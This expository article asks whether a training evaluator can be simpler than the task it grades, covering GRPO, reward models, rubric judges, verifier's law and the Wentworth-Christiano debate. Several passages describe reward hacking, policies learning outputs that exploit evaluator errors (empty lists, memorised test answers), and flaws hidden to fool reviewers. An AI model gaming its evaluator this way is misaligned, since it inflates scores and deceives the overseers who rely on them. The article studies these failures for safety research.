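# Can an evaluator used in training be simpler than the task it grades?

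## What an evaluator does in a training loop and what makes it complex

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs. An evaluator gives each output a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers of large language models use this method after a first phase of training on text, to improve skills such as solving mathematics problems, writing code and answering medical questions. People could give the scores, but a single run can need millions of them, so the evaluator is usually a program, a second model trained to predict human ratings, or a language model instructed to grade.

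Training with an evaluator saves work only if the evaluator takes fewer resources to build and run than the ability it teaches. If grading a medical answer reliably took everything a good doctor knows, building the grader would be about as hard as building the system it was meant to train. Some researchers hold that judging an answer is generally easier than producing one. Others hold that a reliable evaluator inherits the task's complexity, needing about as much specification, computation, data or skill as the task does. An intermediate position is that people can do the hard part in advance, by writing reference answers and grading criteria, and leave a modest model to apply them. Part of the disagreement arises because "complexity" can refer to several different requirements.

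### One training step

The Chinese company DeepSeek described one run in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each step took 32 questions in mathematics, coding or logic for which a correct result was already on file. The policy sampled 16 responses to each question, which differed because sampling is random, and the evaluator scored all 512. An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), then turned the scores into an update. GRPO compares a response only with the other responses to the same question. If a group of $G$ responses has the scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

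$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and responses with a negative advantage less probable. A cap limits how far one step can move the policy, and a penalty keeps it close to an earlier version of itself.

If 4 of the 16 responses are right, and the evaluator gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every score equals the mean and the group carries no information. The training recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still gives the same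 formula, with a small constant that stabilises the standard deviation.

Using scores this way makes the evaluator's job easier in some ways. Adding ten points to every score in a group, or doubling them all, leaves the advantages unchanged, so the evaluator can be quite wrong about a response's absolute quality as long as it gets the comparison within the group right. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division to remove a bias (*Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), so doubling the scores does change its update. In the basic version, every word of a response also shares the same advantage, so the evaluator does not have to find where an argument went wrong.

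Under the same formula, if all 16 responses in a group are wrong and the evaluator accepts one by mistake, that response gets an advantage of +3.87. This is the largest advantage that 16 pass-or-fail scores can produce, and more than twice what a right answer got in the example above. The evaluator's errors therefore affect training most on questions that the policy cannot yet answer.

DeepSeek's run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored responses. The policy's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The evaluator for the mathematics questions was a program that compared the final answer with the one on file and checked the layout. It could not have solved any of the problems itself. This is good evidence that an evaluator can be far simpler than the ability it teaches, provided somebody has already worked out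 the answers.

### Four kinds of evaluator

The simplest kind of evaluator is a program that matches a final answer against a stored one, or compiles code and runs it on test cases. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek chose programs over learned evaluators. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, learned evaluators were prone to reward hacking in large training runs, and retraining them took substantial computation. Reward hacking means that the score rises without the quality it is meant to measure.

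Many tasks have no answer to match. For these, developers often train a reward model on comparisons: a person, or another language model, reads two responses to one prompt and picks the better. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assigns each response a score $r$ and assumes that the probability of preferring response A to response B is

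$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible; for each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the actual choice. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on training from human feedback derives the loss step by step and points out that only differences between scores matter. *DeepSeekMath* notes that a reward model trained on comparisons suits GRPO, which also compares answers to the same question.

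A reward model need not be small. It is usually a whole language model with one added layer that outputs a single number. DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness had the same architecture as the R1 policy it helped to train, so it was no smaller. It learned from 66,000 pairs that an earlier DeepSeek model had judged four times each.

A judge is a language model that a developer prompts to grade responses, without training it for that purpose. The prompt tells it to choose the better of two responses or give one response an overall score. According to Lambert, judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on reward-model benchmarks, but they are cheaper to set up and developers use them widely.

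The judge can also grade with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. It marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula adds up the weighted marks into one reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used rubrics in medicine and science, with 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, each labelled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. Language models wrote the criteria from reference answers. Papers on rubric training often call the judge a "verifier", though it is a language model that gives an opinion rather than a proof.

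### Measuring a model and training one

Any of these evaluators can also measure a finished model, which is a much less demanding job. A finished model's outputs do not depend on the evaluator, so if it wrongly accepts 2% of them, the only harm is that the reported score is two points too high. In training, each wrongly accepted output becomes more likely at the next step. Late in a run, the evaluator is therefore grading outputs that its own scoring, including its errors, has selected. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

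An old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy, so one version of the method in *DeepSeekMath* keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, with 10% of older data mixed in. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by using separate evaluators for training and checking. One judge supplies the proxy reward, the score on which the policy trains. A reference evaluator, made up of three stronger models, stays out of training and checks whether the gains are real.

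Developers usually don't build reward models with the second role in mind. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls this an objective mismatch, because developers train a reward model to classify preferences correctly but want it to produce a good policy, and its benchmark accuracy is "a proxy for a proxy". As for judges, *Judging the Judges* (2026) observes that work on rubric training has consistently treated the choice of training judge as a fixed implementation detail.

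### Four senses of complexity

An evaluator can be complex because its specification is long. The specification is everything that must be written before grading can begin, including stored answers, test cases, rubrics, and instructions to the judge. It can range from one line of code for a whole task to a separate page for every prompt.

Evaluators also differ in how much computation each judgement takes. Comparing two short strings takes almost none. A judge model has to process the whole response and may generate reasoning before each verdict. In a run the size of DeepSeek's, it would make more than five million judgements.

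An evaluator that is learned, rather than written as a program, also needs labels. Lambert puts a typical contract for human comparisons at about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown out while the buyer and vendor settle what they want. He also gives an example where labels cost nothing, in which the prompt asks for a description of the ocean in lower case only and a line of code can check which of two responses complied.

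The last sense is the accuracy the evaluator needs once a policy trains against it, which is harder to know in advance because it depends on the policy. Suppose an evaluator accepts every good response and 5% of bad ones. If half of the policy's responses are good, about 5% of the accepted ones are bad. If only one response in a hundred is good, 83% of those the same evaluator accepts are bad. Random false acceptances would do limited damage, since they wouldn't consistently favor any particular kind of bad response over many steps. They do more damage when they share a feature that the policy can easily produce, such as a confident tone or great length.

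For this last sense, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) surveys mathematical measures of the distance between two reward functions, of which EPIC was the first. EPIC removes differences that don't affect the resulting behaviour, then calculates the distance from the correlation between what remains. This distance gives an upper limit on the difference in performance between policies trained on the two rewards, and a later family of measures, STARC, also gives a lower limit. However, measuring how far an evaluator is from the truth this way requires the true reward. Developers have it for toy problems and tasks with checkable answers, where they least need reassurance about the evaluator.

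### Sorting a list and answering a medical question

Sorting is close to the ideal case. An output is correct if each element is at least as large as the one before it and the output contains exactly the elements of the input. For a million numbers, checking the first condition takes 999,999 comparisons, while sorting them by standard methods takes roughly 20 million. The second can be checked by counting how often each element appears in the input and the output. The evaluator needs no labels, and because the check is exact, no amount of training will find an output that it grades wrongly. But the specification has to be complete. Without the second condition, an empty list would pass, and a policy trained on that evaluator could learn to return an empty list for every input.

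Evaluation becomes harder if the policy has to write a sorting program instead of a sorted list. The evaluator can run the program on a handful of test lists, which still takes little computation and few labels. But a program that stores the answers to those lists will pass, and so will one that fails on any list longer than those in the tests. Showing that the program sorts every possible list requires a proof, and finding or checking one takes much more work than checking that a single list is in order.

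A patient taking an ACE inhibitor, a common drug for high blood pressure, might ask whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. A rubric might require the answer to warn of possible kidney damage, ask about kidney disease and other medicines, and avoid telling the patient to stop the prescribed drug. This rubric fits on half a page, but the next patient's question needs a different one. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on 12,519 medical prompts, which would require roughly 88,000 to 250,000 criteria at 7 to 20 per prompt. A language model can easily write them if it has good reference answers to work from, but then the medical knowledge comes from those answers.

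Applying the criteria takes skill too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority verdict of their reference panel on responses to 1,000 medical prompts. The small, cheap GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of verdicts, and in 10.3% of all verdicts it credited a criterion that the panel rejected. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1%, with 4.8% wrongly credited, but it costs substantially more to run and has many times more parameters than the 7-billion-parameter policy it was used to train. The difference mattered in training, since the policy trained on the weaker judge made gains in score that the panel largely did not confirm. Even the panel is less reliable than the sorting check. Against human graders in medicine and science, its members scored about 80 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure, which is roughly how well human graders agree with one another.

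So the medical evaluator needs few labels and little specification per prompt, but more computation to be accurate enough. An evaluator built for a narrow task can instead need less computation but more labels and specification.

### Reward models and evaluation metrics

Long before reward models became common, researchers in machine translation and summarisation were building metrics, programs or small models that score generated text to measure systems. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that metrics and reward models do the same job, since both take a text and return a score meant to match human judgement. Yet citations between the two research fields made up fewer than 10% of the total in his analysis of papers from 2021 to 2025.

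Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard subset of a test made for reward models, in which the evaluator must pick the better of two translations. On translations from English into Chinese, CometKiwi chose correctly 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o and 79% for Aya Expanse, which has 32 billion parameters. From English into German it scored 68%, between Aya's 69% and GPT-4o's 61%. On translations into English it did clearly worse than GPT-4o, scoring 59% against 77% from Chinese and 59% against 71% from German. CometKiwi therefore beat both models only from English into Chinese, and both were general language models acting as judges, not reward models trained for translation.

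His other experiment tested how well models judge whether the claims in a summary can be traced to the article it summarises. General models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse than an older model trained specifically on human judgements of that kind. Gehrmann adds that other work has found judges outperforming dedicated metrics in similar tests, and that quirks in the human labels could explain part of his result. If the result holds, the simpler evaluator is better at this task, but it required SEAHORSE, a dataset of more than 100,000 human judgements of summaries, and it can grade little else.

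## The case that evaluating is easier than producing

The firmest support for this position comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. One example is the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, which on a map of towns and roads is a round trip that visits every town exactly once. To check a proposed trip through 20 towns, a computer confirms that each town appears once and that a road joins each town to the next, which takes a few dozen steps. Finding a trip can take far longer. There are about 61 million billion possible round trips through 20 towns. Good algorithms avoid trying them all, but the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows exponentially with the number of towns.

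NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do, then for some problems, such as finding Hamiltonian cycles, a computer can check a solution quickly but no general method can find one quickly. The evaluator for such a problem can be a few lines of code.

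There is also reason to think that checking can't be much harder than producing, since anyone with a reliable generator can run it on the same problem and compare its answer with the proposed one. Adding up a column of figures a second time is a check of this kind. The method works when a problem has only one right answer. When there are many, a proposed answer, such as a route for a round trip, may differ from the generator's and still be valid, so a mismatch doesn't show that it is wrong. The method also saves no work, since the checker contains the whole generator, and a developer who is training a policy because no good generator exists can't use it.

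### Solutions that carry their own proof

The NP argument depends on solutions that contain everything needed to confirm them. A round trip meets this condition, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that would confirm, for every map without a round trip, that none exists. Confirming that a round trip is the shortest poses the same problem, because a computer can quickly add up the trip's length, but the total doesn't show that no shorter trip exists. Training doesn't require that proof, since an evaluator that measures length can rank 16 trips for GRPO without knowing the shortest one possible.

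Medical advice can't be checked from its text alone. To judge whether an answer about ibuprofen is safe, the evaluator needs medical knowledge from somewhere else. For some questions, such as whether a given computer program will ever stop, no general checker can exist. Complexity theory gives good reason to believe that some tasks are much easier to check than to do, but it leaves open whether medicine or essay writing is among them.

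How hard a mathematical proof is to check depends on its form. In February 2026 OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that tests whether AI systems can write correct proofs in specialised fields. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. A proof in ordinary prose skips steps that the writer takes to be obvious, and only a reader who knows the field can tell whether they are.

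A finished proof in Lean has no such gaps. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its then-unreleased Astra model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI released a 249-page manuscript along with Lean proofs of all ten results, and that the proofs contained no "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a step they haven't proved yet.

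Some of the results settle two problems in extremal graph theory from the list named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Lean kernel contains no extremal graph theory, yet it can check these proofs line by line. This makes it a clear example of an evaluator that is simpler than the ability it grades.

Somebody still has to put the proof into Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model generated the mathematical arguments and OpenAI helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs. A mathematician also has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original conjecture, because the kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. This is much less work than checking the proof, since the statement is usually far shorter, but it requires someone who understands the subject.

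### Games, products, jobs and research papers

Most work that people pay for can't be checked mechanically, the way a proof assistant's kernel checks a proof. Jan Leike argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is nevertheless easier than generation across a wide range of tasks. He wrote the essay as part of OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The plan was for AI systems to do much of the alignment research while people checked the results, which saves effort only if checking the research is easier than doing it.

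Leike points out that a game is only worth watching if most spectators can tell who is ahead, and a contest is only interesting if few people can play as well as the best. Buyers can compare two smartphones without being able to build either. Companies spend far less time assessing employees than the employees spend working. If those assessments carried no information, companies that skipped them would do better than their rivals. He adds that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to do, even a human researcher who solved alignment could never convince anyone else.

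His most precise example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write, while its four reviewers spend about 12 hours in total reviewing it. In an experiment at the conference, separate committees agreed on whether to accept or reject a paper 77% of the time.

The 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the two would agree 62.5% of the time. At that acceptance rate, 77% agreement means each committee would accept only 54% of the papers the other accepted. Agreement is also weaker evidence than accuracy, since two committees can both favor the same fashionable topic.

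Noisy evaluation can still be good enough for training. Leike says the people who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other around 70 to 80% of the time. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, needed only about 50,000 human comparisons, and he reports that its human preference scores rose as much as if the model had been made more than 100 times larger. This is probably better evidence for his position than the conference is, because the evaluations were used to train a model.

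Leike himself names some exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is yours. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but deciding whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. Generating another example to compare against doesn't help, because a new picture or key gives different data that is just as valid.

He also warns that outputs built to mislead an evaluator may be much harder to judge than ordinary ones. A reviewer who must approve code before it runs, for example, could find it easier to rewrite the code from scratch than to find a flaw someone has hidden in it. This exception matters more for training than his others because, unlike spectators and phone buyers, a training evaluator judges outputs that its own errors have helped to select, even when nobody intends to deceive it. Leike accepts that people can over-optimize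 any measure of research quality, but expects some to remain useful for a while.

### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned the same observation into a prediction about training. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He gives five conditions:

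- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
- An evaluator can check many solutions at the same time.
- The score follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- The score can rank several solutions to one problem, rather than only passing or failing them.

Wei reasons that learning goes fastest when a developer can make many updates, each with a clear signal. One problem that meets all five conditions is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. Wei describes AlphaEvolve, the Google system that worked on this problem, as a very clever form of guess-and-check. DeepSeek's mathematics evaluator meets the first four conditions but gives only right-or-wrong scores. Wei doesn't think this matters much, because averaging such scores over many examples produces a continuous measure.

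Wei doesn't claim that all tasks are easy to verify, and the law doesn't specify how many are. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

The addition example also shows that an evaluator can be simple even when evaluating is no easier than producing. Checking a sum is no easier than doing it, but a computer does either almost instantly. A developer who wants a language model to learn long addition can use an ordinary adding program as the evaluator. That program can already do the whole task, and it is still far simpler than the model it trains.

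When checking is slow, people can often speed it up by preparing in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to grade a competition problem, and a thorough set of tests does the same for many programming exercises. By Wei's standard, the task becomes easy to verify once the key or the tests exist, however much work it took to create them.

As evidence, Wei observes that AI systems have solved most of the benchmarks that researchers have proposed, and that most of these were easy to verify. But he says that a benchmark which failed any of the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks are therefore selected for being easy to verify, so progress on them can't show how much slower progress would be on tasks that are hard to verify.

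### Why a reward model may need less data than a policy

Leike and Wei argue mainly from examples. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, tested a statistical version of the claim, in which an evaluator is easier to learn than a policy from the same limited data. They started from a puzzle about human comparisons. Instead of training a reward model on the comparisons, a developer can train the policy on them directly. A common way to do this is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which puts the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula. The score of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then

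$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ is a constant. A response scores well if training has made it more likely than it was at the start.

The longer route, through a reward model, tends to give better policies. This is surprising because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons and the starting model do, and the policy's new responses add none, since no person judges them. Swamy and colleagues prove that both routes lead to the same policies if the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of scoring functions and the optimisation is perfect.

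Their experiments came out differently. They trained Pythia language models to summarise posts, and GPT-4o judged whether each summary beat a human-written one. Both routes used the same comparisons, the same starting model and the same DPO training. On the longer route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom ones became a new training pair. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters won 49.7% of the time after DPO, and 52.2% after a second pass through the data. When the second round instead used the pairs picked by the reward model, the policy won 59.3% of the time, without any new human judgements.

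Swamy and colleagues attribute the difference to a generation-verification gap, by which they mean that the scoring rule for a task is simpler than the best policy for it. The term usually refers to how much better a model checks answers than it produces them. An early version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) gives the example of a maze. You can recognise a good path by checking that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, but to walk one you need to know the right direction at every point along the way. Similarly, a policy that writes text has to favour, at each word, the words from which a good ending is still possible, while a reward model only has to score the finished text.

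The reward model is usually as large as the policy and could represent functions just as complicated, so the argument can't rest on P and NP alone. It also depends on how neural networks learn. Large networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. If the scoring rule is simple, a modest number of comparisons may be enough to learn it, even when they are too few to determine the whole policy.

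Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that does well under this simple reward model. Let $\Pi$ stand for all the policies the network can represent, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ for the simple reward models, and $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$ for the policies that are optimal for one of them. The longer route only has to choose from the smaller set:

$$\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}) \subset \Pi$$

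DPO has to search all of $\Pi$ using the same data. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if the network can represent the optimal policies, the longer route of training a reward model first finds the policy in the smaller set that best fits the comparisons. They know of no other practical way to restrict the search like this. The longer route saves the developer human labels but takes more computation, because the policy has to generate many responses and the reward model has to score them.

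### Experiments with and without the gap

If the scoring rule for summaries is simple, a small reward model should be able to learn it. Swamy and colleagues had reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters pick the best of up to 25 summaries. The smallest reward model picked almost as well as the largest for a policy with 6.9 billion parameters, and using a larger reward model brought no clear improvement for a policy with 1.4 billion.

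They also tested rival explanations. If the benefit came from the number of new samples, more prompts should have increased it, but nearly tripling the number of prompts only raised the win rate from 56.1% to 56.6%. To test whether the benefit came from reward models making better use of varied data, they repeated the experiment with comparisons between summaries from a single model, labelled by GPT-4o. The reward model still raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%.

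One experiment limited the policy's summaries to two words to try to remove the gap in difficulty between producing and evaluating. Two words take hardly any planning, so writing a good summary should be about as simple as recognising one. The round with the reward model raised the win rate by 1.3 points, from 21.9% to 23.2%, compared with 9.6 points for full summaries.

Their other experiment used a more complicated scoring rule, ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a reference summary. Neither the policy nor the reward model saw the references. A reward model would have to know every reference to predict the score perfectly, and a policy that knew them could copy them out. Here the reward model didn't help. The score went from 0.354 to 0.352 with it, while a second pass of DPO raised the score to 0.358.

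The explanation predicts both results, but neither fully isolates the gap. Two-word summaries are so short that a better policy has little room to improve on them noticeably. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the reward model may have learned the scores badly, and a poor reward model would be no use whatever the reason for its errors. All of these experiments also used one kind of task, fairly small policies and only one extra round of training, so they show little about whether a reward model stays reliable over a long training run.

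The ROUGE-L test also helps explain why answer keys work. A program that has the reference summaries can calculate the score with very little computation, while a model without them has to predict their wording, which is very hard. DeepSeek's mathematics evaluator also had the reference answers. But a policy can work out the answer to a mathematics problem from the question, and learn a method that works on other questions, whereas the content of a post doesn't determine exactly how a particular person summarised it.

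The early version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also varied the amount of data, and the reward model kept its advantage of 10 to 12 points as the number of comparisons fell. In theory the advantage should disappear with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would determine the best policy directly. The experiments never came close to having that much data, and most developers probably won't either, because human labels are expensive.

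### Learning to check without learning to produce

Swamy and colleagues measured the accuracy of reward models as well as the quality of policies. The DPO formula turns any language model into an implicit reward model by calculating a score from the model's own probabilities. An explicit reward model, the usual kind, has an added scoring layer. On comparisons kept out of training, the explicit reward model with 1.4 billion parameters had a likelihood of 0.593, a measure of how much probability it gave to people's actual choices, against 0.526 for the DPO version. Swamy and colleagues attribute the gap to the implicit model having to learn something as complicated as writing good summaries, while the explicit model only has to recognise them.

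Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, reject this explanation. They call a reward model a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct response at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. They then prove that an implicit reward model can meet this standard even if

$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x) \cdot e^{\delta / \beta}$$

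where each side contains the total probability of producing any correct response. The score depends on how much a response's probability has changed since the start, so correct responses can all score higher and still be extremely rare. Suppose that the starting model finds a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, and that $\delta$ equals $\beta$. The trained model can then rank every correct answer above every incorrect one while finding a correct answer less than three times in a trillion attempts.

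The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but not that training will find it. Razin and colleagues therefore trained both kinds of reward model on Hamiltonian cycles, starting from a Pythia model with one billion parameters. Each prompt described a graph, the equivalent of the map of towns and roads, and each comparison paired a valid cycle with an ordering of the same points that was not a cycle. On new graphs, the explicit model picked the valid cycle 98.0% of the time and the implicit model 99.3%. But when the implicit model had to generate cycles itself, it produced no correct ones, even for the graphs it had trained on.

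This is direct evidence that a language model can learn to check solutions without being able to produce them. However, the test pairs came from a fixed dataset, and a policy in training might find wrong routes that the reward model scores higher than the wrong routes in that dataset.

Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness of implicit reward models to their reliance on particular words. An explicit model scores a response from its internal representation of the text, which tends to be similar for sentences with similar meanings. In an implicit model, raising the score of one sentence may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. The researchers trained both kinds to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed. Both kinds always chose correctly on the original wording, and the explicit models did so on paraphrases too, but the implicit models chose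 correctly on only about 2% of paraphrases.

After training on general chat data, the explicit models beat the implicit models on new examples of the same kind, by 75.2% to 64.6%. On mathematics and code, which were new to both, the implicit models were ahead by 72.0% to 62.1%. That lead is hard to explain if the implicit models did worse on chat because they had to learn generation, since producing a correct answer in mathematics or code is often much harder than checking one.

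Razin and colleagues' objection affects only Swamy and colleagues' explanation of why explicit reward models are more accurate. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may still explain why reinforcement learning with a separate reward model gives better policies than DPO, but they suggest that DPO's reliance on particular words could be another cause. The ROUGE-L result fits this suggestion too, because ROUGE-L rewards particular words, so a method that relies on them should be at no disadvantage. The result for two-word summaries fits it less well, since one would expect a reliance on particular words to do at least as much harm when a response contains only two words.

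## The case that a reliable evaluator is as hard to build as the system

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the NP argument proves less than it seems to. NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so he takes the argument to show only that when solutions are easy to check, checking them is easier than producing them. That is true, but it gives no reason to expect many problems in medicine or software engineering to have solutions that are easy to check.

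His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is easy, since a program can just print one word and end. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it halts. If a perfect checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, halting only if the prediction is that it won't. The checker would be wrong about this program, so a perfect checker can't exist.

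Henry Rice proved a broader result in 1953. If a property concerns what a program does, not how its code is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, cites Rice's theorem to support its claim that developers can't expect to build a perfect evaluator for AI coding systems.

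Wentworth's comparison is lopsided, as several commenters objected, but it is the relevant one for training. The policy needs only one good response to each prompt and can stick to methods that work, while the evaluator has to score whatever the policy produces. Two of the commenters' points are right about the theory. One pointed out that the generator's counterpart to checking every program would be writing every program that halts, which is also impossible. Another noted that complexity theory compares solving a problem with checking a solution to the same problem, and that checking is then never harder, because the checker can run the solver.

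Wentworth argues that checking can be so hard because the checker must work for every input, which matters most when something is searching for inputs the checker gets wrong. Reinforcement learning is such a search, even if the policy has no intention to deceive.

An evaluator can avoid the impossibility results by rejecting whatever it can't decide. For example, a checker that accepts only programs without loops or recursion will never accept a program that runs forever. But it rejects most useful programs, and a policy trained on it would never learn to write them. A better checker could allow loops that repeat a fixed number of times, and a still better one could allow more. Each extension takes work, and no checker that always returns a verdict can accept every program that halts and reject every program that doesn't.

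### Recognising a product of two primes

Halting is an extreme case, because no amount of computation is enough to decide it for every program. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested a milder example, the semiprime, which is the product of two primes, such as 15. It is easy to make a large semiprime by multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. But given only the product, which has about 2,000 digits, nobody knows a practical way to tell that it is a semiprime without factoring it, which would take far too long. A fast evaluator could reject numbers with small factors, but it would still accept a product of three large primes.

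The blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) uses the same arithmetic to show that checking can be far easier than producing. Recovering two primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. The two examples differ in what the evaluator receives. An evaluator given only the number has to factor it, while one that is also given the factors only has to multiply them and confirm that each is prime.

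A developer could therefore require the policy to supply the factors. Another commenter argued more generally that the generator should have to prove its claim, and that the verifier can send back any answer whose proof is too hard to check. This works for semiprimes because anyone who makes one by multiplying two primes already knows the factors. A doctor can also give reasons for advice and cite studies, but confirming that the advice is safe for a particular patient still takes medical knowledge.

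### Sending work back and searching for flaws

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who helped develop training from human feedback, replied to Wentworth in the comments. He compared the halting example to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It is easy to make a 12-inch pile, which nobody would dispute is tall enough. A pile of 6.0000001 inches is much harder to judge, because it takes very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall". But whoever ordered the pile can ask for a taller one instead of settling the question. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program whose behaviour isn't obvious.

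In training, an evaluator sends work back by giving it a low score. This is a strong reply, because an evaluator can reject many good responses and still teach the policy to write ones that are easier to judge. Wentworth answers that rejecting work only helps with outputs that look doubtful. An adversary would look for outputs that fool both the person and the checker, and those wouldn't look doubtful.

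They also disagreed about everyday evaluation. Christiano argued, with examples like Leike's, that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one and that people often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth replied that reviewing is easier only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, he expected that almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers under such a rule either, and that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work to AI. He agreed that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. The verifier has to search everywhere for a flaw that an attacker needs to hide in only one place.

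Christiano's remedy is to give the search to another AI system, since a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. He challenged Wentworth to name a security hole that is hard to confirm even then. Wentworth replied that a lack of known examples is very weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice the ones they couldn't verify. He suggested looking at contests for deliberately obscure code. Christiano answered that researchers can study areas where the truth becomes known later. If someone claims to have found a security hole and nobody can follow the reasoning, the claimant can still prove it by breaking in. Christiano had also looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly when shown them.

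Another commenter raised a problem after Christiano had withdrawn from the discussion, and he didn't respond to it. You can confirm a flaw by checking one case, but to confirm that there are no flaws you have to rule them out in every case. You can therefore fix every flaw that the AI system points out and still not know whether any remain.

How much this matters depends on whether the critic misses flaws by chance or because it can't recognise them. Suppose a program has ten flaws and a critic has a 90% chance of finding each one in each round of searching. If the rounds are independent, the chance that it has found all ten is 35% after one round and 90% after two. Repeated searching then gives good assurance, though never certainty. But if the critic can't recognise one of the ten, it won't find that flaw however many rounds it runs. In training, a policy could then produce that flaw more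 and more often without losing reward.

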